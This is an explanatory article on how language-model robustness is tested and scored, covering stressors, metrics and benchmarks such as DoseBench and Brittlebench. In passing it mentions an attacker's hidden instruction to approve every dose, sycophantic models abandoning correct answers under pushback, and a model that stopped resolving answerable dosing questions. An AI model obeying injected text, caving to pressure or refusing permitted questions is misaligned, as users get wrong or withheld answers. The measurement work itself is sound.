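# How the robustness of language models varies across domains and stressors, and what counts as acceptable robustness

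## What a robustness test measures

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that responds to text with text. Researchers usually measure how good a model is at a task with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The share of questions the model answers correctly on the unchanged test is its baseline accuracy. Benchmark questions tend to be correctly spelled, complete, and free of irrelevant details, unlike many of the questions people type into a chatbot or a hospital system.

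Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs or working conditions change in ways it should cope with. A robustness test changes the questions or conditions and compares the results with those from the unchanged version. Each kind of change is called a stressor. Examples include typing errors, rewording, irrelevant text and, for a model that works with other software, a tool that stops responding. Many stressors are meaning-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer the same.

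Results also depend on the domain, a field of use with its own language, tasks and consequences of error, such as medicine, law or customer service. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) defines a domain more narrowly, by the type of text, when it was written, and who wrote it or appears in it. Under this definition, a doctor's notes and a patient's forum posts about the same illness belong to different domains, even though both are about medicine.

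Official definitions are looser. The US standards agency NIST adopts an international specification under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", without specifying which circumstances or which kind of performance. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, note that researchers have no standard definition, which makes their studies hard to compare, and propose one broad enough to include safety and fairness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on technical standards for AI, treats robustness as dependent on what should stay stable, what the system must withstand and where it operates, rather than as a fixed property of the system. That view seems right, and it implies that a buyer learns very little from a claim that a model "is robust" without those details.

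### One medication question, six ways

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DoseBench from 230 consumer questions about two common painkillers. Most of the questions came from Reddit, and the researchers based the answers on the dosing rules on US drug labels. Extra Strength Tylenol contains 500 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) per caplet, and the rule for adults is two caplets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. The made-up question below applies that rule.

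| Version | Question | What a robust model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I took two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets at 8 a.m. and no other medicine in the past day. May I take two more at 11 a.m.? | Answer no, because only three hours have passed |
| Typing errors | I took two Extra Strenght Tylenol capelts at 8 a.m. and no other medicne in the past day. May I tkae two more at 11 a.m.? | Give the same answer |
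| Everyday words | Had two Extra Strength Tylenol at 8 this morning, no other meds in the last day. OK to pop two more at 11? | Give the same answer |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus: My sister is visiting from Denver this weekend. | Give the same answer |
| False claim | The original, plus: I read that Tylenol doses only need to be two hours apart. | Ignore or correct the claim, and still answer no |
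| Missing fact | I took two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets earlier and no other medicine in the past day. May I take two more now? | Decline to answer yes or no, and ask when the first dose was |

The false claim counts as a meaning-preserving change because a user's mistaken belief does not alter the label. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, also require changes to keep both the task and the correct answer. They put false health claims in front of public-health questions, with a note that the evidence did not support them. The claims still lowered the accuracy of four small models (Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano) by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered it by 1.4 points.

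A tester has to check case by case whether a change preserves meaning. A typo that turned "8 a.m." into "3 a.m.", for example, would make the elapsed time eight hours and change the correct answer to yes.

Removing the time of the first dose also changes the correct answer, because nobody can say yes or no until the user supplies that time. A tester who still marked "no" as correct, because it matches the original answer, would be rewarding a guess. The mistake would be easy to overlook here because "no" is also the cautious reply. Kousar and colleagues label such questions "ambiguous", along with questions that need a clinician's judgement. Mistral-7B recognised 7.1% of the 42 questions with that label, and GPT-5.6-terra recognised 78.6%.

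In open conversation, a model has no fixed label to pick, and a good reply can take several forms. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, accepts any reply that acknowledges the gap, expresses suitable uncertainty or asks a clarifying question. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many of the shortened prompts did not call for caution. Of the 33 that Afrasyab reviewed, 14 were still answerable and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks where caution was irrelevant. Two independent clinicians rated 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost important information, and judged 46% and 68% of them appropriate. Even by the more lenient rating, about a third of the replies were too confident.

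### CheckList and HELM

Software engineers had long tested programs by feeding them inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought that practice to language systems with a method and tool called CheckList. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks one skill on many simple cases, such as whether a system that rates the mood of a text understands "I didn't love the food".
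- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output alone. Most of the table above consists of invariance tests.
- A directional expectation test changes the input so that the output should move in a known direction.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on commercial products that classify text as positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines changed the classification in 5.6% of cases for Microsoft's product, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's. Replacing one place name with another, which has no bearing on whether a passenger is happy, changed Google's classification in 20.8% of cases. Those systems date from 2019 and 2020 and are only of historical interest, but these types of test are still used.

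Directional tests are less common than invariance tests, but they catch a failure that invariance tests cannot. If the second dose in the Tylenol question is moved from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m., the answer becomes yes, because seven hours have passed and the daily total is only four caplets. A model that refused every dose would pass all the meaning-preserving versions in the table and fail this one. GPT-5.4-mini had a similar problem in DoseBench. When Kousar and colleagues added a reminder to check dose, timing and missing information, the model stopped approving prohibited doses altogether, but it also left most answerable questions unresolved, and its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%.

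Repeating a question unchanged tests a model's consistency, which is different from its robustness. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "reliability" for consistent, dependable output and "robustness" for performance that holds up under a change. A consistent model can still be wrong often. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model in DoseBench, with 93.6% of its repeated answers matching its usual one, but it was right on 54.8% of the questions.

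HELM, by Liang and colleagues, made robustness a routine part of comparing models. In 2022 they ran 30 language models under standardised conditions and reported robustness beside accuracy and five other measures, such as fairness and efficiency. Their stressors were mild, such as changed capitalisation and common misspellings, but their scoring was strict, taking the worst result across the altered versions of each question. Some models still did badly. The score of a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about books and film scripts. HELM applied these invariance tests only to tasks such as question answering and classification. For long written answers, Liang and colleagues found it hard to specify how the correct output should change. Directional tests were rarer still because they needed specially written variants, which existed for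 two of the 16 main test sets.

### Three things that share the name

HELM measured whether a model's result stays the same when a single question is altered slightly. Liang and colleagues call this local robustness and distinguish it from two other properties that are often also called robustness.

A robustness test can measure performance on a different population of inputs. Suppose a model does well on DoseBench, which covers adults and US labels, and a pharmacy then offers it to parents asking about small children. The parents ask new questions with different rules behind them, rather than altered versions of the test questions, so a model that copes with any number of typing errors may still get them wrong. Researchers call such a gap between the cases in testing and the cases in use "distribution shift".

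The other is resistance to deliberate attack. An attacker wants the model to fail and can try one wording after another until something works, such as a hidden instruction to approve every dose. A successful attack shows that a harmful wording exists and that a determined person can find it. It is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer with a headache will get a wrong answer, just as a test of ordinary stress is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve. An organisation may well need both figures, but it shouldn't use one in place of the other.

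Balendran, Béji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, draw the lines in much the same place. They sorted 274 papers, many of them about medical images, and arrived at eight concepts of robustness. Among these are accidental changes to the input, new populations or care settings, and attacks, with intent as the difference between an accident and an attack. (The remaining concepts, such as errors in the training labels, mostly concern how developers build a model.)

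Other authors do not clearly separate adversarial attacks from other tests of robustness. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) put spelling mistakes and very long prompts under "adversarial robustness", along with real attacks. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual healthcare benchmark, distinguishes robustness from adversarial attacks but then lists adversarial attacks among its robustness tests.

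Mixing attacks with ordinary stress affects what the published evidence can support. Chang and colleagues reviewed 33 robustness studies of language models in medicine and found attack-style prompts in 39% of them. By their count, only 11 studies used scenarios that a clinician might plausibly produce in routine work. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they classed a study of small talk in medical questions as implausible, under "intentional misrepresentation", although patients and doctors do chat. A more generous reading would reclassify a few studies, but much of the medical literature on robustness would still test something other than ordinary use. From here on, robustness means stability under ordinary changes and performance on new populations, and attacks appear only where a study has mixed them with ordinary stress.

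### Why a good score on the clean test is not enough

Liang and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and robustness across their 30 models. Part of that correlation is nearly automatic, since a model that cannot answer the clean question will seldom answer a garbled one. If the most accurate models were always the most robust, testers would need only the baseline score. Still, a low baseline is good grounds for ruling a model out.

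A high baseline is weaker evidence because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, test questions often come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. A model can learn a shortcut, such as treating a word like "never" as a sign that two statements contradict each other. The shortcut works as well on the test as it did in training, but fails once the wording changes. BERT and RoBERTa, two research models of the time, scored about 91% at deciding whether two Quora questions were duplicates. Swapping two letters changed BERT's answer in 18.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 12.0%.

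Zhao and Yang tested Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, and both models classified 73 correctly. With a false claim in front of each tweet, Llama classified 70 correctly and Qwen 54. The sample is small, but a gap of 16 tweets is hard to attribute to chance, and it could not have been predicted from the models' identical baseline scores.

Clean tests leave some abilities unmeasured. Exam questions supply every fact needed to answer them, so they don't test whether a model notices that a fact is missing. The models in Afrasyab's study had high accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but some of them gave far too confident replies to the shortened conversations.

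Stress tests give conflicting results. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) reports that typing errors made no difference to the scores of four older models, including GPT-4o and o1, on questions about drug labels. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), typing errors in a clinical term took 5.9 points off the score of a system that searches trial data, while brand names, abbreviations and lower case made almost no difference. Both tests involve misspelling in medical questions, so the difference must come from details such as which word is misspelled, what the system does with that word and how the tester scores the results.

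A test result alone is not enough to determine how much failure is acceptable. Zhao and Yang translate their 7.2-point loss into roughly one additional error for every 14 queries, which may be a nuisance for a researcher sorting tweets. If someone is asking about a second dose, the seriousness of those errors depends on whether the model wrongly approves doses or wrongly rejects them. In DoseBench, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%.

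## How robustness scores are calculated and why they disagree

Two testers can give two models the same questions and disagree about whether one model is more robust, because one tester subtracts the scores and the other divides them. Suppose model X answers 90% of the questions correctly on the unchanged test and 81% after a tester adds typing errors, while model Y falls from 60% to 54%. The tester who subtracts finds that X lost 9 percentage points and Y lost 6, and so rates Y as more robust. The tester who divides finds that both models kept 90% of their original scores, and so rates them as equally robust.

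| Score | Formula | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | baseline accuracy − stressed accuracy | 9 points | 6 points |
| Accuracy ratio | stressed accuracy ÷ baseline accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Growth in errors | (stressed error rate ÷ baseline error rate) − 1 | 90% | 15% |

Y loses fewer points, and the ratios are equal. When the questions contain typing errors, X's wrong answers nearly double, from 10 to 19 in every 100, while Y's rise from 40 to 46. All three calculations are correct, but a buyer would probably want to know first how many wrong answers to expect. Anyone who chose Y for its smaller drop would get more than twice as many wrong answers on such questions as with X.

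Growth in errors makes a small drop look large when a model starts near 100%. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the errors but adds only one per 100 questions. The ratio would be 0.99 in that case, which makes the doubling easy to miss. It would also be 1.0 for a model that scores 10% both with and without the stressor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software. It caps the ratio at 1, so an agent that improves under stress gets the same score as one whose performance doesn't change.

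Some researchers report the relative drop, which is 1 minus the ratio. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two problems with calculating it question by question and then averaging. A fall from 80% to 10% counts as a loss of 87.5%, while a rise from 10% to 80% counts as a gain of 700%, so a few improvements can swamp the average. The relative drop is also undefined when the model got the original question wrong and some variants right, because the formula then divides by zero. They propose an older statistic, Cohen's h:

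h = 2 arcsin √(stressed accuracy) − 2 arcsin √(baseline accuracy)

Cohen's h has the same magnitude whether a score rises or falls between two values, and it can be calculated for any pair of scores. It gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100% than to equal changes in the middle. It is −0.26 for model X and −0.12 for model Y, so by this measure X's drop is about twice as large as Y's. However, few readers can convert −0.26 into a number of wrong answers.

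### Worst cases and collapse points

Most robustness tests use several variants of each question, and an average over them can hide one that does serious damage. Testers therefore often report a worst case, which they calculate in two quite different ways:

- Worst variant: calculate accuracy separately for each kind of change, and report the lowest figure.
- Worst result per question: count a question as correct only if the model gets every variant of it right.

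Suppose a model answers all 100 questions correctly in their original form, and each of five rewordings makes it fail a different ten. Scoring the model on its worst variant gives 90%, while taking its worst result on each question gives 50%, because the model fails half the questions under some wording. HELM used the second method. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models cope with altered prompts, uses the first, along with the range between the best and worst variants. Adding variants can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so two such scores are comparable only if they use the same variants.

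When a stressor comes in several strengths, a tester can also ask how much of it a model withstands. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applies each kind of change at five levels of severity and looks for the collapse point:

collapse point = the lowest severity level at which accuracy is below 0.80 × baseline accuracy

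The threshold would be 72% for model X and 48% for model Y, so neither has collapsed in the example above. Tying the threshold to the baseline makes weak and strong models comparable, but it also means that the collapse point has little to do with whether a model is good enough for a job. A clinic might well stop using model X at 85%, long before it falls to the threshold. A model that falls to 81% of its baseline at the first level and stays there never counts as collapsed.

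Golsefid also calculates a weighted accuracy called stability, in which each question counts in proportion to how much of its text changed. If accuracy is higher than stability, the model fails mainly on the heavily altered questions. The weights come from matching characters, so a paragraph of harmless padding can get more weight than a few typing errors in important words.

### When accuracy stays the same but answers change

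Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and after a rewording it again gets 70 right. Ten answers may have gone from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is zero, but the flip rate is 20%:

flip rate = questions whose answer changes ÷ all questions

Ackerman and colleagues found this kind of cancelling in seven older models. Flan-T5-XXL scored 13% on trivia questions both before and after the changes, so the average effect was zero when gains and losses could offset each other. When they counted gains and losses alike, the effect was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the gains look like luck. Given a passage about calculus, Llama 2 wrongly answered "yes" when they asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but correctly answered "no" when they put the question in capital letters.

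*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows how flip rate and accuracy limit each other when a tester reorders the options in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy under any two orderings can differ by at most the flip rate, because a model that keeps its answer to a question is either right both times or wrong both times. A low flip rate therefore guarantees a small accuracy drop, but a model can flip on many questions even when its accuracy barely changes. Accuracy also limits the flip rate, because a question that flips must be wrong under at least one ordering. With K orderings and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate cannot exceed K × (1 − A). A model that averages 95% over four orderings can flip on at most 20% of questions, while a weaker model can flip on far more. Across 41 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues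 found a correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. Comparing the flip rates of a strong model and a weak one will therefore often repeat what their accuracy scores already showed.

A tester can measure flips without an answer key, which is useful where experts disagree or labels are expensive. But as DoseBench showed, steady answers can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues studied one way to reduce flips, which is to ask each question in a given order and in reverse, then combine the two results. This removed about a third of the flips, but in some cases the model then gave the same wrong answer each time.

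Published flip rates also differ in what they count. Ok and colleagues count a question as one flip if any ordering changes the model's answer. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), a study of how models extract facts from medical records, calculates a flip rate for each example across several paraphrases. If one paraphrase in ten changes the answer, the first method counts one flip, while the second gives that example a flip rate of 10%.

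The direction of the flips matters more than the choice between conventions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven leading models by replaying an answer with and without a line of pushback from the user. A single flip rate counts a model that corrects its mistake the same as one that abandons a correct answer under pressure. In the 100-question example, a tester should report ten gains and ten losses instead of 20 flips.

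### Splitting the variation between questions and wording

A model may get some answers right and others wrong because some questions are harder for it, or because the wording changes the result. Algebra can separate these two sources of variation. If each answer is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and p is the accuracy over all questions and wordings, then the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). For each question i, pᵢ is the share of its wordings that the model answers correctly, and every question has the same number of wordings.

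- Wording part: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals p − (average of pᵢ²).
- Question part: the variance of pᵢ from one question to another, which equals (average of pᵢ²) − p².

Adding the two parts cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves p − p², which is the total variance p(1 − p). Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the wording part divided by this total.

Two models with 50% accuracy each have a total variance of 0.25, but their brittleness scores can differ. Suppose the first passes every wording of half the questions and fails every wording of the rest. Each pᵢ is 1 or 0, so the wording part is zero and the brittleness score is 0%. If the second passes half the wordings of every question, each pᵢ is 0.5, the wording part is the whole 0.25, and the brittleness score is 100%. An organisation using the first model might learn which questions it fails and send those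 to a person. This wouldn't work with the second model, because it fails some wordings of every question.

However, a brittleness score is the share of a model's variance that comes from wording, so a high score may not matter if the total variance is small. A model that gets 99% of the wordings of every question right has a total variance of only 0.0099, but all of it comes from wording, so its brittleness score is 100%. The model that always fails half the questions scores 0%, yet almost anyone would choose the 99% model. A brittleness score should therefore appear alongside the model's accuracy.

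The split also depends on the variants being comparable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Otherwise, a tester who changes both the wording and the answer format will attribute the effects of both to the wording.

### Chance differences between runs

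A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Testers often try to prevent this by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that repeats its tests many times, found that results still varied at that setting. Providers of commercial models seldom guarantee that a repeated request will give the same result.

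This randomness can pass for sensitivity to wording. Suppose wording has no effect on the second 50% model, which simply gets each question right half the time by chance. If a tester runs each of many wordings once, about half will pass and half will fail, exactly as before. The brittleness score comes out near 100% when the true effect of wording is zero. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once and accordingly treat their wording part as an upper limit. Their full derivation has three parts:

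total variance = question part + wording part + run-to-run part

A tester has to run each wording several times to separate the wording part from the run-to-run part. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly in wording j. The run-to-run part is the average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), and the wording part is the variance of pᵢⱼ between wordings of the same question, averaged over the questions. With enough runs, the estimates of pᵢⱼ for the coin-tossing model all approach 0.5, so the wording part shrinks to zero and the run-to-run part accounts for the whole 0.25. With only five runs per wording, chance would still add about 0.05 to the wording part unless the tester subtracted it.

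Chance inflates other scores in the same way. If a model answers every question correctly 95% of the time, whatever the wording, and each question has five variants run once each, its worst result per question would average 77% (0.95^5). Two runs of the identical question would differ in correctness 9.5% of the time. A simple safeguard is to ask the unchanged question twice and report this flip rate next to the one for the stressor. If repetition alone gives a flip rate of 10%, a stressor with a flip rate of 12% has had very little effect.

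Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much results can vary between runs of the same prompt in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. In December 2025 they asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompts ranged from a version with spelling errors to one that assigned the model a creative persona. Repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality, and the choice of prompt accounted for 36%. For the number of ideas, repeated runs accounted for 34% and the choice of prompt for 4%. A tester who ran each prompt once and counted ideas could easily have mistaken random variation for an effect of the prompt. The task is open-ended, so repeated runs would probably account for less of the variance on questions with one right answer.

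Researchers seem to disagree about how much repetition helps. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs each, and calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error on the median model's score by only 14%. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems, which repetition cannot reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found large gains from repetition when comparing two models on the same questions. On 164 programming problems, a gap between two models had to reach about 11 points to be convincing if the tester ran each problem once and treated the models' scores as separate samples. Matching the models problem by problem and averaging repeated runs reduced the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

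The two findings are compatible. Hard problems lower both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of difficulty, and random variation between runs makes up a larger share of what remains. A robustness test also compares results on the same questions, with and without the stressor, so the benefit of repeating it should be closer to what Wang found than to what the programming study found.

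### Comparing long written answers

For a right-or-wrong question, repeated runs give two pass rates that a tester can compare directly. Long written answers have no pass rate unless somebody grades them, and two replies can differ in every sentence but give the same advice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the whole spread of answers in four steps:

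1. Collect the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the changed prompt.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the original answers are to one another. Then measure how similar they are to the answers from the changed prompt.
3. Calculate the gap between those two sets of similarities. This is the size of the effect.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the gap each time. The share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value, and a small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

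Step 2 measures how much the answers vary when nothing has been changed, which provides a control that a single pair of answers lacks. The method detects a change in meaning but doesn't show whether the new answers are worse. Its results also depend on the similarity measure, which might rate two replies as almost identical when they differ only in recommending 500 mg or 5,000 mg. A medical tester would therefore still need someone to check the doses.

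### Humanity's First Exam

For some uses, the average matters less than whether a model succeeds every time. This can be scored as the chance of success on all of k repeated runs. If pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i on one run, the score is the average of pᵢᵏ across all questions. With k = 4, a model that always passes the same half of the questions scores 50%, while a model with a 50% chance of passing each question on each run scores 6.25%.

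*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied a stricter version of this score to 18 recent models in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

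For each question, the researchers calculate the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be correct. Six correct answers give 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and fewer give 0. They multiply the results for the four questions in a family, then average over all the families. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore lowers its score from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the family score. Gaps between models were also wider on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the family score (63.0% against 92.4%). Refusals explain some of the family-score gap, because Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% if its refusals had counted as correct.

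These family scores can't be calculated from the single-try results alone. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because it kept failing the same few questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

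The 86% does not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had failed, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were collected. More than half the questions include a picture, and visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored 83% to 97%. Some variants also have a different correct answer from the original, so the family score combines robustness to rewording with skill at similar questions. There is no comparable human figure, because people answered the original questions only once, with 91% accuracy, and were not asked to answer 16 times in a row.

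### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the decision that someone has to make with it.

| Decision | Most useful score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models to buy for the same job | Stressed accuracy | Baseline accuracy, on the same questions for both models |
| How many extra errors staff will have to correct | Accuracy drop | How often the stressor occurs in real use |
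| Whether to replace a model or prompt that people already rely on | Flip rate, with gains and losses separate | The flip rate when nothing changes |
| Whether users can safely phrase a question in their own way | Worst result per question | The number of variants and of runs |
| How poor an input can get before the system should reject it | Collapse point | A minimum accuracy chosen for the job, in place of 80% of baseline |
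| Whether to work on the wording of prompts or on the hard questions | Variance split | Accuracy, and several runs of each wording |
| Whether a change affects long written answers | Comparison of answer distributions | An expert's view of whether the new answers are worse |
| Whether a system can work without anyone checking each result | Success on all of k runs | The reason for choosing k |

The accuracy ratio is missing because it is rarely enough on its own to guide a decision. It is useful for summarising results across tests with very different baselines, provided the baselines appear next to it.

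The choice of k should depend on how the system will be used. If it handles 30 similar requests between checks, k should be 30. A model that is right 99% of the time on each request, with independent errors, would get all 30 right only 74% of the time.

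## Which kinds of stress harm language models most

Typing errors lower the scores of almost every language model researchers have tested. Stray punctuation around a prompt drastically lowers some models' scores and barely affects others, while having another model reword the prompt usually has little effect. Models do worst on questions that rest on an impossible premise. In one 2026 test, three of the four models hardly ever recognised that the premise was impossible.

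Any ranking of stressors by harm depends partly on how heavily testers apply each one, because there is no common unit of stress. Nobody can say how many typing errors equal one irrelevant paragraph, and a mild stressor applied heavily can do more damage than a severe one applied lightly.

### Brittlebench

In October 2026 Romanou and colleagues, at Meta and two universities, published the broadest comparison of stressors so far. They took six multiple-choice tests, which cover academic subjects, school science, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science, and altered the prompts in four ways:

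- Word-level changes: typing errors, missing short words such as "of", words split or run together, and extra spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation: a persona, an emotional appeal or some explanation added to the question.
- Paraphrase: new words, new sentence structure or a free rewrite, all written by the model GPT-4o.

The typing errors were frequent, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results are a lower limit on what it could do.

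Three experts and a second GPT-5 set-up checked the four word-level changes most likely to alter an answer. GPT-5 assessed 2,400 altered questions and flagged five as having lost crucial information, a preservation rate of 99.8%. Some of those failures involved phrases like "greater than", where splitting the words can change the logic. The experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. These checks show that the answer could still be worked out, but not that a person could read the question easily.

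The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over the six tests for some of the stressors. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | Typing errors | Missing short words | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Persona | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
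| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 5.3 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −1.8 |

Typing errors and missing words lower every model's score by a fairly similar amount, but quotation marks lower GPT-5's score by less than one point and Llama 3.1-8B's by more than 21. Small gaps between models mean little here because results vary so much from one test to another. GPT-5's 9.3-point loss from typing errors, for example, has an uncertainty range of about 4 to 17 points.

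A single stressor changed the ranking of the six open-weight models, which excludes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks changed it most. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the researchers ran each variant only once and some of the models scored less than three points apart before any stressor was applied. Still, anyone choosing between two close models based on one benchmark score should expect that their order could easily change.

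The brittleness score, the share of variation in correctness that comes from wording or format, was around half for most open-weight models and above 25% for the two commercial ones. Wording and format accounted for more than half of the variation on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. On the other four tests (TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC), most of the variation came from differences between questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know the material in MMLU and GPQA about equally well, and so differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. This is conjecture, and it seems more plausible for MMLU than for GPQA, where the questions are hard enough that some of these models may often be guessing, and almost any alteration can change a guess.

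### Golsefid's severity ladder

Brittlebench applied most of its stressors at one strength. In August 2026 Golsefid published a study that varies the strength. A language model wrote altered versions of 100 school arithmetic problems, using seven families of changes with five levels each, and automatic checks kept 4,473 of the 5,673 versions as tests. In six families, the correct answer stays the same and the levels run from mild to severe. In the seventh, each level makes the problem unanswerable for a different reason.

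In Golsefid's tests, overall accuracy between the unchanged problems and level 5 fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 89% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini and from 72% to 41% for Phi-4-mini. These falls overstate the effect of ordinary stress, because level 5 includes the questions with impossible premises. Golsefid sets a model's collapse point at 80% of its baseline accuracy. All four models fell below that threshold under conflicting instructions and on unanswerable questions, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did under rewording, noisy spelling, changed formatting or extra context.

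### Typing errors

Testers imitate bad typing by replacing, swapping, repeating or deleting letters, and the model should answer as if the spelling were correct. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on reading, common-sense and arithmetic questions, with 10% of the words containing one error each. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when letters were replaced with those on neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when letters were swapped. With "um" and "you know" added instead, it was 84.0%.

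Accuracy fell as errors increased. Averaged across the four models and four tasks, it was 74% on the clean questions and below 40% when 30% of the words contained errors. As Romanou and colleagues added more typing errors, the performance of Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B also declined fairly steadily.

Part of the loss in arithmetic comes from the design of the test. Zhu and colleagues let errors fall on numbers, and a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly is still marked wrong. Of the problems they had solved in clean form, the models got 77% wrong when a swap fell on a number and 33% wrong when no swap did. The 33% is a fairer measure of the harm from bad typing, and it is still high. Brittlebench kept its typing errors out of equations, which may help explain why its models lost 4 to 9 points with errors in about half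 the words, while Zhu's open-weight models lost 11 to 17 with errors in a tenth of the words.

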